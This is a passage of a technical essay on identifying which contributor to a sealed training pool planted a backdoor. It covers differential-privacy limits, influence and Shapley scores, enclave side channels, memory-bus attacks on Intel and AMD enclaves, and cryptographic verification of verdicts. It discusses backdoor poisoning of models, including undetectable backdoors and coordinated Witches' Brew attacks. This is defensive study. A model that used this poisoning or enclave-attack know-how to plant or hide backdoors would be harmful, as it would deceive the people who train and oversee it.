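These limits apply to every procedure, so better attribution cannot get around them. At ε = 4.5, hearing G named could raise someone's estimate of the chance that G was the poisoner from 10% to 91%. An accusation is useful only if it changes what people believe about one contributor's data, which is what contributor-level privacy is meant to prevent.

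The same inequality applies to training. If the training procedure had contributor-level privacy with ε = 1, and the trigger worked in 0.1% of runs on clean data, G's poison could raise that to at most 0.27%, so there would rarely be a backdoor to trace. But with only ten contributors, the training noise would have to hide the effect of a tenth of the pool, which would probably ruin the model.

#### Protecting patients instead of contributors

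Under example-level privacy, neighbouring pools differ in one training example. G's poisoned and clean shares differ in 500, so the inequality applies 500 times and the limit becomes e^(500ε). Even with ε = 0.01, this allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which is more than the 90 needed to name G reliably. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out finding G, though it doesn't ensure that a procedure will do so.

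Differential privacy also protects the man whose scan the insurer has. Suppose ε = 0.1, and the enclave would name the cancer clinic in 10% of such inquiries if his scan were not in the pool. If his scan is in the pool, it can name the clinic in at most 11.1%. The protection is weaker for people with many records. If 20 of his scans are in the pool, the effective ε is 2 and the limit rises to 74%.

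Example-level privacy thus fits the purpose much better, because it hides individual patients while letting the enclave expose a contributor with hundreds of bad examples. But it is difficult to produce an accurate answer that provides this privacy.

### Why influence scores need so much noise

A private procedure usually adds random noise to its answer. The noise must be large enough to hide the greatest change that any one example could cause in any possible dataset. This change is called the procedure's global sensitivity, and Fu and colleagues show that it has no useful upper limit for influence scores.

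The main cause is the inverse curvature, which can enlarge one example's gradient enormously in a flat direction. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, most of the curvatures lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Damping adds a constant λ to each curvature, but this can move a negative curvature closer to zero and so enlarge its inverse. With λ = 0.01, for example, a curvature of −0.01 becomes zero, and its inverse is infinite.

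The Fisher matrix has no negative curvatures, so damping limits the enlargement to a factor of 1/λ. Researchers typically set λ between 0.001 and 0.1, which allows a factor of 10 to 1,000. Noise large enough to cover this enlargement would be larger than the scores.

Clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, limits the sensitivity directly, but the scores vary too much for any one maximum to work well. Among 100 training examples in the digit experiment, most scores were close to zero, such as 0.00001 in size, while a few outliers were around 10. A low maximum makes the outliers look alike, but raising it requires adding noise that hides the other scores. Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity stayed above the average score.

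This is less damaging for traceback than for a data market, which has to pay every owner a fair price. An inquiry can work with inaccurate scores for the 999,500 harmless examples as long as G's 500 stand out as a group, and they might do so even if clipping gave them all the same score. Fu and colleagues did not test whether they would.

Retraining doesn't avoid the problem. Fu and colleagues computed Shapley values for a small set of digits, changed one label, and recomputed them. The largest change was between one and five times the average value with four of the five estimation methods, and over 100 times the average with the simplest method.

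#### When the training was already private

TracIn is easier to make private because it uses no inverse curvature. If the enclave trains with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step, all the checkpoints are differentially private. A TracIn score depends only on those checkpoints, the faulty input and one training example. The enclave can therefore give an owner the score of its own example without revealing more about anyone else's than the checkpoints do.

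The noise changes the scores. Fu and colleagues compared the 100 most influential examples for models trained with and without it, and the lists overlapped by 52% at ε = 68 and 47% at ε = 4. Finding mislabelled examples still worked reasonably well on their small CIFAR-10 network.

This guarantee doesn't cover publishing scores for the whole pool, since each score comes from the raw gradient of a private example. But an enclave might still publish a contributor's name. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so if the checkpoints are fixed, changing one example can move a contributor's top-32 average by at most 2/32, or about 0.06. Noise a few times that size could hide the example, and G's hypothetical score of 0.8 might still rank first. The total privacy loss would include both the training and the answer. This is an inference from the formulas. The privacy noise added during training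 might also weaken the backdoor or the scores.

### Counting neighbours

Wang and colleagues designed a score that one example can hardly change. Their method, TKNN-Shapley, replaces the K nearest neighbours with all the training examples within a fixed distance τ of the test input. The classifier's accuracy on that input is the share of those neighbours with the correct label, or the accuracy of a random guess if no examples are that close.

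The Shapley value of a training example then depends on the example itself and three counts of the other data:

- the number of examples in the pool
- the number within distance τ of the test input
- the number of those neighbours with the correct label

Adding or removing one example changes each count by at most 1, so the three counts together have a sensitivity of √3. The program adds noise to the counts and computes every Shapley value from the noisy results. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation below 10. In the original version with K neighbours, removing one example can move others into or out of the vote, and the possible change is much larger than a typical score.

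Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and measured how well the private scores identified them. On the three datasets they report in most detail, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.95 for ε from 0.1 to 1. Adding noise directly to the older scores gave about 0.5. The membership attack on the private scores also fell to about 0.5. Colluding owners gain nothing by comparing their scores, because all the scores come from the same noisy counts.

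An enclave could use the same idea without Shapley values. It could count each contributor's examples with the attacker's label and a fingerprint close to the faulty input's, add noise to the counts, and publish only which contributor has the highest. If most of G's 500 images were counted, noise of about 10 would barely affect the result but would hide any single patient.

The difficulty is in choosing a model to compute the fingerprints. For complex data such as images, Wang and colleagues assume a public model, so the private data affect only the counts. But a public model has not learned the backdoor and may give dissimilar fingerprints to two stamped pictures of different things. The backdoored model is more likely to give them similar fingerprints, but it was trained on private data, so the privacy guarantee would have to cover its training too. Another limitation is that TKNN-Shapley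 measures the data's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier, not to the network that contains the backdoor.

### Restricting answers and questions

Even without a formal guarantee, the contributors can limit what the answer reveals. The simplest way is to release only one name and keep everything else sealed. This prevents the reconstruction attacks of Shokri and colleagues, which need the training examples themselves, but the insurer could still find the right hospital.

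A threshold helps with that. The enclave could name a contributor only if at least 50 of its examples scored highly, and otherwise return "nobody". One patient's scan would then rarely change the answer. The rule would still catch five contributors who split the 250 documents needed for the gibberish backdoor into 50 each, but it would miss ten who supplied 25 each. It would also fail to protect a patient's record if an attacker knew that a hospital had exactly 49 similar records and wanted to know whether it had a 50th. Random noise is meant to cover such cases.

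*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Ostman, 2026) proposes contributor-level scores for federated learning with secure aggregation, which hides each participant's individual update. One of the scores, Everybody-Else, leaves each participant out of its own evaluation, which makes the score harder to manipulate. An enclave could adopt the same rule, so that G couldn't supply the test images used to judge whether G is guilty. Although secure aggregation protects the inputs to the calculation, the published scores can still leak information.

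#### Who may ask, and how often?

A limit of 20 inquiries would cap the total disclosure from names at about 66 bits. With a differentially private procedure, 20 answers at ε = 0.1 each would add up to ε = 2. Fu and colleagues see this accumulation as a major obstacle to scoring entire datasets, but an inquiry into a backdoor needs far fewer answers. If all reporters shared one limit, however, G could use it up with false reports before anyone found the trigger. A separate limit for each reporter would prevent this, provided that G couldn't invent new reporters.

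Checking each question before answering it would stop more abuse than counting questions. The enclave could require the reporter to supply a trigger, stamp it on a set of public images, and run the traceback on those images only if the model gave the attacker's answer for most of them. The coloured square would pass this test, but the insurer's scan would not. Text is harder to check, because someone could submit a patient's name as a supposed trigger. The test would also reject reports of attacks that use no trigger, such as Witches' Brew.

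Anyone who approves the questions has to see them, and a question about a real fault may involve a patient. Fu and colleagues point out that the scores can expose the question too. Each plain influence score is the inner product of the faulty input's gradient and a training example's gradient, so a data owner who knows enough of its own gradients and scores can work out the faulty input's gradient. A hospital that reported a misdiagnosis could therefore reveal something about its patient to the contributors under investigation.

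#### Telling only the owner

The enclave could also give each score only to the contributor that owns the data. Fu and colleagues consider this easier to protect than publishing all the scores, because the owner already knows the example. The scores would help an honest contributor find mislabelled images or discover that an intruder had tampered with its files.

But if G planted the backdoor, telling only G would warn G and leave the other nine uninformed. So the enclave would have to publish G's name and send the list of 500 examples to G alone. G could then correct an honest mistake, but the others would have to accept the accusation without seeing the evidence.

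## What can leak while the enclave computes, and what could replace it?

Even if the answer is limited, the machine's operator can observe signs of how the enclave computes it. The enclave hides the contents of its memory, but not how long each step takes, which parts of the memory and disk the program uses, or how large its messages are. Indirect signals like these are called side channels when they reveal something secret.

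These measurements can be precise. *TDXRay* (2026) presents a software tool that a malicious cloud operator could run against enclaves that use Intel's TDX. According to AMD's notice about the research, *TDXRay*, the tool tracks a program's memory accesses by page and by cache line, which are usually blocks of 4,096 and 64 bytes. AMD's *SNPeek* concerns a similar toolkit for AMD's own enclaves, SEV-SNP. AMD considers both kinds of observation known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. Intel replies in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Whoever writes the traceback program is therefore responsible for preventing it.

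### The operator may learn the answer first

Suppose the program reads the gradient sketches one contributor at a time and keeps a list of the 32 highest scores in the whole pool, writing to it only when a new score beats the lowest one there. A sketch of 4,096 two-byte numbers fills two pages, so the operator can tell which sketch the program has just read and whether a write followed. Writes have become rare by the time the program reaches G's data. G's poisoned images then cause a burst of writes and fill the list. The contributors will receive only G's name, but the operator already knows the positions of 32 suspect images in G's files.

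Other steps can leak as well:

- If the program opens the original of the closest match to check its hash, the operator sees whose encrypted file it reads.
- If the enclave retrains without A, then without B, and stops when the backdoor disappears, the operator counts seven runs and knows that the culprit is G.
- If the enclave sends a list of 500 suspect examples to G alone, the length of the encrypted message identifies G.

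The thresholds and random noise protect the released answer but don't stop these leaks. An insurer with a patient's scan might get the answer "nobody", because one matching image is too few to name a hospital. An operator working with the insurer could still see that an image from the cancer clinic had moved to the top of the list. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a traceback system, but all of these leaks follow from the way ordinary programs work.

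### Doing the same work for every answer

The remedy is an oblivious algorithm, which makes the same sequence of memory accesses whatever the data contain. To sort four numbers this way, a program compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. After each comparison it writes both numbers back, smaller one first, even if their order hasn't changed. The operator sees the same five steps for every set of numbers. The program also has to choose the order by arithmetic, since jumping to different instructions could affect the timing.

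Oblivious sorting takes more work than ordinary sorting. Bitonic sort, a common oblivious method, needs about 110 million comparisons for a million numbers, compared with roughly 20 million for an ordinary sort. De Viti, Sheff and colleagues measured oblivious sorting inside Intel and AMD enclaves in *CoVault*, a system for analysing personal data. Two consecutive sorts of 60 million records took 4.6 minutes, using one processor core at a time. At that rate, sorting a million scores would take a second or two.

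The program can maintain each contributor's top-32 list without a full sort. For each new score, it can compare the score with all 32 entries on that contributor's list and write both values back after every comparison. This takes 32 million comparisons for the pool, and the pattern of writes no longer depends on the scores.

Padding hides sizes. The enclave can send every contributor a message of the same length, with dummy entries for those whose data was not implicated, and can finish all ten retraining runs even if the first one gives the answer. Padding text takes more computation. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the longest has 4,000, padding them all to 4,000 quadruples the computation needed for their gradients.

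Text can also leak before scoring begins, because a language model looks up each token in a table of vectors and the row it reads depends on the token. The program could hide which row it needs by reading the whole table for every token, but that would be slow. Doing the lookup in a confidential GPU's own memory might hide the row from the main processor, but this would need testing.

### A full scan or an index?

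Comparing the faulty input with every sketch is easy to make oblivious, because the program reads the same million sketches in the same order for every inquiry. For the fine-tuned model, this scan takes 8 to 27 seconds over the encrypted link to the GPU.

An index would be faster. It might divide the sketches into 1,000 groups of similar ones and search only the ten closest to the faulty input, cutting the reading time to between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. But the choice of groups depends on the input, so the operator would learn which part of the pool resembles it. If the contributors expect 20 inquiries over the life of the model, saving less than half a minute on each is hardly worth that leak.

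The choice is harder for a pretraining pool of a billion documents. Scanning its 82 terabytes of sketches would take between 2.3 and 7.5 hours over one link, or less than an hour if eight GPUs shared the work and the disks supplied data fast enough. That is still tolerable for a rare inquiry. The two-stage search needs less computation because it computes gradients only for the million documents closest to the faulty input, but the operator sees which documents the enclave fetches.

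CoVault has a method for such lookups that would help:

1. One enclave sorts the encrypted records by a hash that depends on a secret key, which puts them in an order that looks random.
2. A second enclave sorts them again with a key of its own, so that neither enclave knows the final order.
3. A joint computation that uses both keys works out where a wanted record now lies.
4. The enclaves fetch the record from that position, which tells the operator nothing about what it contains.

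The operator would still notice if two lookups went to the same position, so the contributors would need a fresh shuffle for each inquiry. De Viti and colleagues shuffled 600 million records in 58 minutes, but their records were short enough to fit in 88 gigabytes of memory. The documents here would take up about 4 terabytes.

### Attacks on the hardware

Oblivious code does not protect the data if an attacker can get past the enclave's memory protection. Since 2025, researchers have disclosed four attacks that do this with a device attached to the server's memory.

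| Attack | Disclosed | Enclaves affected | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | $50–$1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, plus control of the server's software | $50–$1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
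| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Under $200 |

The prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) for the first two attacks, The Hacker News (2025) for TEE.fail, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* for DDRop. Whoever operates a sealed pool's machine has all the access these attacks need.

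AMD and Intel both replied that their enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD said it would provide no mitigations, first in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and again after TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). For Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives some extra protection, and advised customers to check how well a machine's owner guards it. AMD has released fixes for at least one other physical attack that it also considered out of scope, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

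De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, trace their attack to the lack of a freshness check. The processor can check that data in memory are properly encrypted, but not that they are the latest version. Old files with valid tags pose the same problem, but the contributors' hash tree does not cover memory. The consequences are worse on Intel's TDX, where the team could forge attestations, than on AMD's SEV-SNP.

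Some attacks need no physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) covers a flaw that let a malicious host run its own code inside AMD enclaves. AMD rated it medium severity and issued updates for most of the affected processors in 2025. Tom's Hardware covers another attack, Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read an AMD enclave's memory and forge attestations.

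#### Whose machine is it?

Forged attestations are especially dangerous for a sealed pool, because contributors send their keys to any machine that passes the check. Without breaking into the agreed data centre, an attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key, and pose as the agreed enclave. The attacker would then receive the contributors' keys and could read all their data. GPUs offer no separate protection. TEE.fail shows that stolen attestation keys can be used to run AI workloads without any enclave while still passing Nvidia's checks.

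*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. Contributors would check this number against the one in the attestation. The chip maker's own certificate ties each attestation key to a particular processor, so a key from the attacker's server would come with the wrong number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. AMD and Intel have similar schemes for their own products.

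This keeps out an impostor but not a dishonest data-centre employee, whom Sakurai leaves outside the threat model. The contributors would have to trust the operator's locks and staff, although they chose an enclave to avoid trusting the operator. Sakurai sees little prospect of a hardware fix soon. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

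### A pool kept for years

An attacker may have ten days to break into the enclave during a training run, but has years if the pool is kept for traceback. If the chance of someone breaking in before the contributors could react were 5% a year, the risk would be about 0.14% over ten days and 40% over ten years. The 5% is an assumption, but any constant yearly risk adds up in this way.

The operator can also copy the encrypted files now and wait for a way to get the key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which went on sale in 2021. A firmware update can fix a bug, but it can't replace a stolen secret that is built into the chip. Older processors eventually stop receiving updates, and a data centre may sell them. If the enclave sealed its training log with a key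 derived from one processor, whoever buys that processor can take their time trying to extract the key.

Contributors can shorten the exposure. In CoVault, every data source agrees in advance on which queries are permitted, who may ask them, and when the system stops returning results. A traceback agreement could set similar terms. The contributors could also split the key to the log so that any seven of the ten could restore it together. No enclave would then hold the key between inquiries, and G could not block an inquiry by refusing to cooperate. Neither measure would help if an attacker had copied the key during an earlier inquiry.

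### Cryptography in place of the enclave

Secure multi-party computation (MPC), the method behind *UTrace*, doesn't require trusting a chip maker. To protect a secret number x, one server might hold a random number r and another x − r, so that neither learns x but together they can calculate with it. The data stay secret as long as the servers don't pool what they hold. Standard MPC methods are also oblivious, meaning that their memory accesses don't depend on the secret data. But MPC is slower, and *UTrace* takes weeks of preparation.

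Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. Yang, Gao and Zheng (2025), in *Sell Data to AI Algorithms Without Revealing It*, use it to compute influence scores for a data market, where a buyer wants to know whether a seller's records would improve its model. They call their method the Trustworthy Influence Protocol. It has four steps:

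1. The buyer computes a gradient sketch for its own test data, corrects it for curvature, and encrypts the result, v.
2. The seller computes a sketch g(z) for each record z and encrypts it with the buyer's public key.
3. A broker, who cannot decrypt either, computes the encrypted inner product of v and g(z) for each record.
4. The buyer decrypts the inner products and reverses their signs. The resulting score, s(z) = −v · g(z), is negative if the record should lower the loss on the test data.

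The sketches come from small adapters attached to the model, so they are far shorter than full gradients. These are the results, with the number of examples worked out from the reported times:

| Model | Numbers per sketch | Examples scored | Correlation with unencrypted scores | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 8,292 | About 6,000 | 1.00 | 15 minutes |
| BERT, film reviews | 4,676 | About 67,000 | 0.97 | 2.8 hours |
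| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 384 | 21 | 1.00 | 3.1 seconds |

Encryption thus hardly changes the scores, although the GPT-2 result comes from only 21 examples. Scoring took about 0.15 seconds per example for all three models. That time barely changed when the sketch was 20 times as long, although Yang, Gao and Zheng expect it to depend mainly on the sketch's length. This is probably because the encryption packs thousands of numbers into one block, so a short sketch takes as long as a long one. Scoring the pool's million examples at a single checkpoint would take about 42 hours on one machine.

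The protocol also did well at comparing whole hospitals. In 50 simulated markets, a hospital scored the records of up to ten other hospitals, then trained on them to see how much they helped. The scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the actual benefit, compared with 0.91 for cosine similarity. Random scores reached 0.35, because the average ignored the sign of each correlation and each market had only a few sellers. The training was a single pass that adjusted only the model's last layer, and none of the hospitals had poisoned its data.

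A guilty contributor would be a serious problem for this protocol because sellers compute their own sketches. G could submit sketches of clean images, whereas an enclave would compute the sketches from the files it trained on. The sellers also need the model's parameters. They encrypt their sketches with the buyer's key, so the buyer could read them all if the broker passed them on.

The buyer also sees a score for every example. An investigator would rather see only the average of each contributor's 32 highest scores, but this type of encryption is designed for addition and multiplication, and finding the highest scores requires comparisons. An average of all the scores would be easy to compute but would hide the poisoned examples.

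### Splitting trust between chip makers

CoVault combines enclaves with MPC. Each data source splits its records into two random-looking parts and sends one to an Intel enclave and the other to an AMD enclave. The two enclaves then compute the answer together under MPC, so an attacker who breaks into only one gets no readable records. Both enclaves sit in the same data centre because the method needs about 2.8 gigabits a second of bandwidth in each direction for every pair of processor cores.

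De Viti and colleagues tested it on simulated records of encounters between mobile phones, which could help track an epidemic. They ran queries on 28 million records with up to 22 pairs of cores. Using a model based on these measurements, they estimate that a query on 166 billion records would take 1,074 pairs of cores a day.

These figures depend on a fast protocol that can leak one bit if one side cheats. The cheating side can use that bit to answer any yes-or-no question about the data in the query, such as whether a
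particular man's scan is in a medical pool. The system halts when it detects a mismatch, but the bit may already have leaked. A protocol without this leak would need about 13,000 pairs of cores for the same query.

Using enclaves from two chip makers protects well against a flaw in one company's product, such as StackWarp, but less well against TEE.fail and DDRop, which affect both companies' enclaves. De Viti and colleagues consider it very unlikely that anyone would break both, but a dishonest technician in a shared data centre might have physical access to both machines. DDRop affects AMD's enclaves less, which leaves some protection.

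| Approach | What the contributors must trust | Largest relevant test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave | The chip makers, the data centre's staff and oblivious code | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, with no traceback | 7–31% more time on one GPU, and perhaps a minute per inquiry |
| MPC (*UTrace*) | Servers that do not collude | 50,000 images from ten contributors | 16–57 days of preparation, then 44–217 seconds per inquiry |
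| Homomorphic encryption | Contributors who compute honest sketches, and a broker and key holder who do not collude | About 67,000 film-review sentences | 0.15 seconds per example |
| Two makers' enclaves with MPC | At least one of the two enclaves staying secure | 28 million short records, with no machine learning | About twice the cores of the simplest MPC |

Combining approaches might work best for the ten contributors. They could train the model in an enclave, the only option here that can handle a large model, and have the enclave make the gradient sketches. Before shutting down, the enclave would split each sketch into random-looking parts and send them to servers run by different contributors in different buildings. An attacker who broke that type of enclave five years later would find no log to decrypt.

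The servers would use MPC only for the inquiry. A million sketches of 4,096 numbers at ten checkpoints require 256 times as many multiplications as *UTrace*'s image test. If the time grew in proportion, an inquiry would take about three hours with servers trusted to follow the protocol, or 13 to 15 hours with protection against servers that break it. Nobody seems to have built this combination, and it would still expose the whole pool to anyone who broke into the enclave during training.

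## How can contributors check a verdict on data that nobody may inspect?

Suppose the enclave names contributor G, and G insists it is innocent. Contributors can't inspect each other's data, so G can't search the rest for a better explanation. To check the verdict, G would want evidence for five facts.

| What G wants to check | Evidence | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| These examples came from G | G's digital signature on a hash of its data | Someone with G's encryption key could add bad examples in G's name |
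| Training on them produced this model | An attested record with hashes of the data, the code and the model | The model owner could plant the backdoor and blame G |
| This log comes from that training run | Hashes of the checkpoints and sketches in the same record | Someone could substitute the log of another run |
| The approved traceback code processed this trigger | Attestation of the traceback enclave, with hashes of the log and the faulty input | The operator could use an input that resembles G's data |
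| The code's output was "G" | The output's hash in the same signed statement | Someone could change the name on its way out |

Tests on the finished model can't replace the record of training. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, cites a proof that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. If the model owner could have planted one, a fault in the model is weak evidence about G.

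### Tying the data to the model

The AES-GCM tags that CalTrain checks are not enough to establish the first fact. G shares the key used to make those tags with the enclave, so anyone who steals the key can make equally valid tags. A digital signature uses a private key that G never shares, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The next step is to show that training used the files G signed. Training programs shuffle the examples, and an ordinary hash of a dataset changes with their order. *Sentry* (2025) instead keeps a running sum of hashes for each data provider as batches reach the GPU, and this sum doesn't depend on order. After one pass over the data, G's sum should match the digest G signed. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses a similar kind of hash to record the data handling and training of large generative models.

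The enclave can then attach these hashes to its attestation. Rizzini and colleagues write an attestation as

q = Sign(sk, m ∥ nonce ∥ ud)

where sk is the hardware's secret key, m a hash of the code and its starting state, and ∥ means "joined to". The nonce is a fresh number chosen by whoever is checking, so an old attestation won't pass. The last field, ud, can hold any data the program supplies. A training enclave could fill it with a hash of the contributors' digests, the model and the log, and a traceback enclave with a hash of the log, the faulty input and the verdict.

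Published hashes can leak information too. If the enclave published a hash of every example, an insurer with a patient's scan could hash the scan and look for a match. Adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each example before hashing prevents this.

### A record of every step

Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, a system they first called ExclaveFL, built a chain of this kind for federated learning. They point out that an enclave usually attests its code only once, when it starts. That doesn't show whether a data provider skipped a cleaning step in the seventh round of training. VerifiableFL therefore makes a record of every step:

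1. The program hashes the step's inputs and outputs.
2. The hardware signs these hashes together with a hash of the code.
3. The participant responsible for the step signs the record too, so that an auditor knows whom to blame for a violation.
4. The auditor connects the records wherever one step's output hash matches another's input hash.
5. The auditor looks for unapproved code, missing connections and steps in the wrong order.

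If a provider swaps its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes. If the organisation combining the updates leaves one out, the connection for that update is missing. The auditor can detect both problems without seeing any data. A traceback could be another step in the chain, although Guo and colleagues don't include one.

The records add little overhead. With four data providers, training was 7% to just under 10% slower than without protection for five of the six models, the largest of which had 137 million parameters. The sixth, a tiny image classifier, was 29% slower because it trains so quickly that fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time. Signing a record took 3 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte took 0.69 seconds. At that speed, the enclave could hash the 230-gigabyte training log of the ten contributors' fine-tuned model in under three minutes.

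VerifiableFL runs its steps in what Guo and colleagues call exclaves, which protect a program from tampering but hold no secrets. The signing key stays in a separate security processor, where a leak from the program's memory can't expose it. AMD doesn't allow outsiders to change that processor's firmware, so the team had to imitate this part in software. Exclaves don't hide data, so a sealed pool would still need an ordinary enclave. An attacker who could forge attestations, as some of the hardware attacks allow, could forge the whole chain.

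In a survey, Rizzini and colleagues compared 13 systems against seven claims that a participant might want to verify, and found that none covered all seven. Ten systems addressed whether the server had combined the updates correctly, six addressed whether the training was correct, and only two tied the training to a dataset that the participant had committed to in advance. The researchers consider VerifiableFL the most complete design, but note that no standard hardware supports it yet.

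### Valid evidence for a wrong answer

A complete chain proves that the agreed code produced the verdict from the agreed data, but not that the verdict is correct. When four contributors jointly carried out a Witches' Brew attack, *UTrace* flagged none of them. An enclave running the same method would have returned the same wrong verdict with a valid attestation.

The contributors could measure the method's error rate on their own pool. The enclave would pick a contributor at random, add a harmless trigger to some of its examples, fine-tune a copy of the model on the altered data, and check whether the traceback identified that contributor. Fifty trials would give a rough error rate for that kind of trigger, but not for untested kinds of attack.

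### Checking the scores with less computing power

Karchmer and colleagues propose a way to check attribution scores without trusting the party that computed them. A prover with a lot of computing power calculates the scores, and a verifier with much less decides whether to accept them.

As with datamodels, the scores should predict what happens when training uses only part of the data. Let x list which examples take part, with +1 for those included and −1 for those left out. Let f(x) be the model's behaviour after training on that selection, and let a be the list of scores. The prediction is the sum of the scores multiplied by the entries of x, written ⟨a, x⟩, and its average squared error is

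mse(a) = E[(f(x) − ⟨a, x⟩)²]

The verifier could estimate this error by training on a few random selections, but a low error isn't enough. An error of 0.22 may seem acceptable until someone finds scores with an error of 0.022. A prover that pays contributors according to their scores could halve every score and save half the money. The verifier therefore needs to know how far the scores are from the best possible ones, a*:

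mse(a) − mse(a*) ≤ ε

It can estimate mse(a*) without finding a*. The method compares models trained on overlapping selections of data. The way their behaviour diverges as the overlap shrinks shows how much of it comes from examples acting separately, which scores can capture, and how much from combinations, which they can't. The protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier chooses random selections of the data, about 1/ε³ of them, and a random seed for each. It secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking and sends the full list to the prover.
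2. The prover trains a model on each selection and returns all the models with its scores.
3. The verifier retrains the marked ones and rejects the scores if any model differs from the prover's.
4. It uses the prover's models to estimate the best possible error, and trains about 1/ε² new models to estimate the error of the submitted scores. It accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

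If the prover is honest and its scores are the best possible, the verifier accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover cheats, the verifier accepts scores more than ε worse than the best with probability at most δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The number of training runs the verifier performs grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε² and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

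#### What the guarantee would mean for G and H

Suppose G and H each supply enough poison to plant the backdoor, and f is 1 if it appears and 0 if not. If each contributor takes part with probability one half, then

f = ¾ + ¼x_G + ¼x_H − ¼x_G x_H

The best scores give G and H ¼ each, so they identify both. The last term depends on the combination of G and H, and it leaves an error of 1/16, or 0.0625, that no scores can remove. If the prover sets H's score to zero to protect H, the error rises by another 0.0625. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee doesn't prevent the verifier from accepting this. To rule it out, ε has to be below 0.0625.

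That takes many training runs. Karchmer and colleagues report no experiments and give no exact number of runs, but their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and squared errors between 0 and 1, the bound gives about 16,000 runs for the last step alone. Training that many of the small image classifiers used by Ilyas and colleagues, at 17 seconds each, would take about three days on one GPU. Training a large language model that many times would be impractical.

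Ten contributors form only 1,024 combinations, so a verifier could train a model on each combination with less work than the protocol requires. The protocol is more useful for scores on a million individual examples. Repeating some of the retraining runs behind a verdict about a contributor would be a simpler way to check it.

The protocol could run between two enclaves, a large one as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier. Both need the training data, so contributors would have to send their keys to both, and a break-in at either would expose the pooled data. But the verdict would no longer depend on the prover's enclave being sound, especially if the two used chips from different makers. The verifier would have to keep its choice of models to check secret, because a prover with that information could falsify the others. This arrangement is an inference from the theory.

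Karchmer and colleagues also explain that proof that a program ran correctly would not be enough, because a prover could run the agreed program on unrepresentative selections of data and still get bad scores.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation on hidden data is correct while revealing nothing else about the data. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's key, so a stolen attestation key would not help anyone forge a proof.

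*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZK-DaVal, a system for data markets that lets a seller prove that its claimed Shapley score, estimated from gradients, follows from its private data and the buyer's model, without revealing either. The proof covers both training and scoring, because training already computes the gradients that the score needs. The team tested the system on two image classifiers, LeNet-5, which has about 60,000 parameters, and the larger VGG-11. They report that checking a proof takes a negligible and constant amount of time.

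Making the proofs is the slow part. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* reports about three seconds per training step on a table of credit-card customers with up to 23 features. At that rate, the 10,000 steps in one pass over the ten contributors' pool would take about eight hours. For medium-sized image networks, Rizzini and colleagues cite 6 to 22 minutes per step, so the same number of steps would take 42 to 153 days.

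Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, avoid much of this cost by leaving training out of the proof. They imagine a group of hospitals selling data for $1 million, where the market's operator secretly moves 5% of the payment from a small rural hospital to a large client. Nobody else can detect this without seeing patient records. The system prevents it as follows:

1. Each hospital publishes a commitment, a digest that fixes its data without revealing them. The buyer does the same for its test data.
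2. The operator sorts all the examples into buckets, so that similar ones tend to land together.
3. It computes each example's Shapley value from the number of examples that share a bucket with the test data.
4. It publishes a proof that the values follow from the committed data, and sends each hospital only its own values.

The operator assigns each example to a bucket by recording which side of each of K random planes it lies on. Two examples separated by an angle θ land in the same bucket with probability (1 − θ/π)^K. With ten planes, this probability is 35% at 18 degrees and 0.1% at 90 degrees. The operator repeats the sorting with new planes to reduce the effect of chance.

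Generating a proof took seconds to minutes, and checking one took less than 4.6 seconds. Across 12 datasets, the values were nearly as good as those from an exact nearest-neighbour method.

This resembles CalTrain's search, so a similar proof might show that G's fingerprints are the closest to a faulty input's. The operator sees everyone's data in readable form, so in a sealed pool an enclave would have to do the operator's work. The contributors would also need attestation, or a much larger proof, to show that the fingerprints came from the released model.

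### Framing a rival

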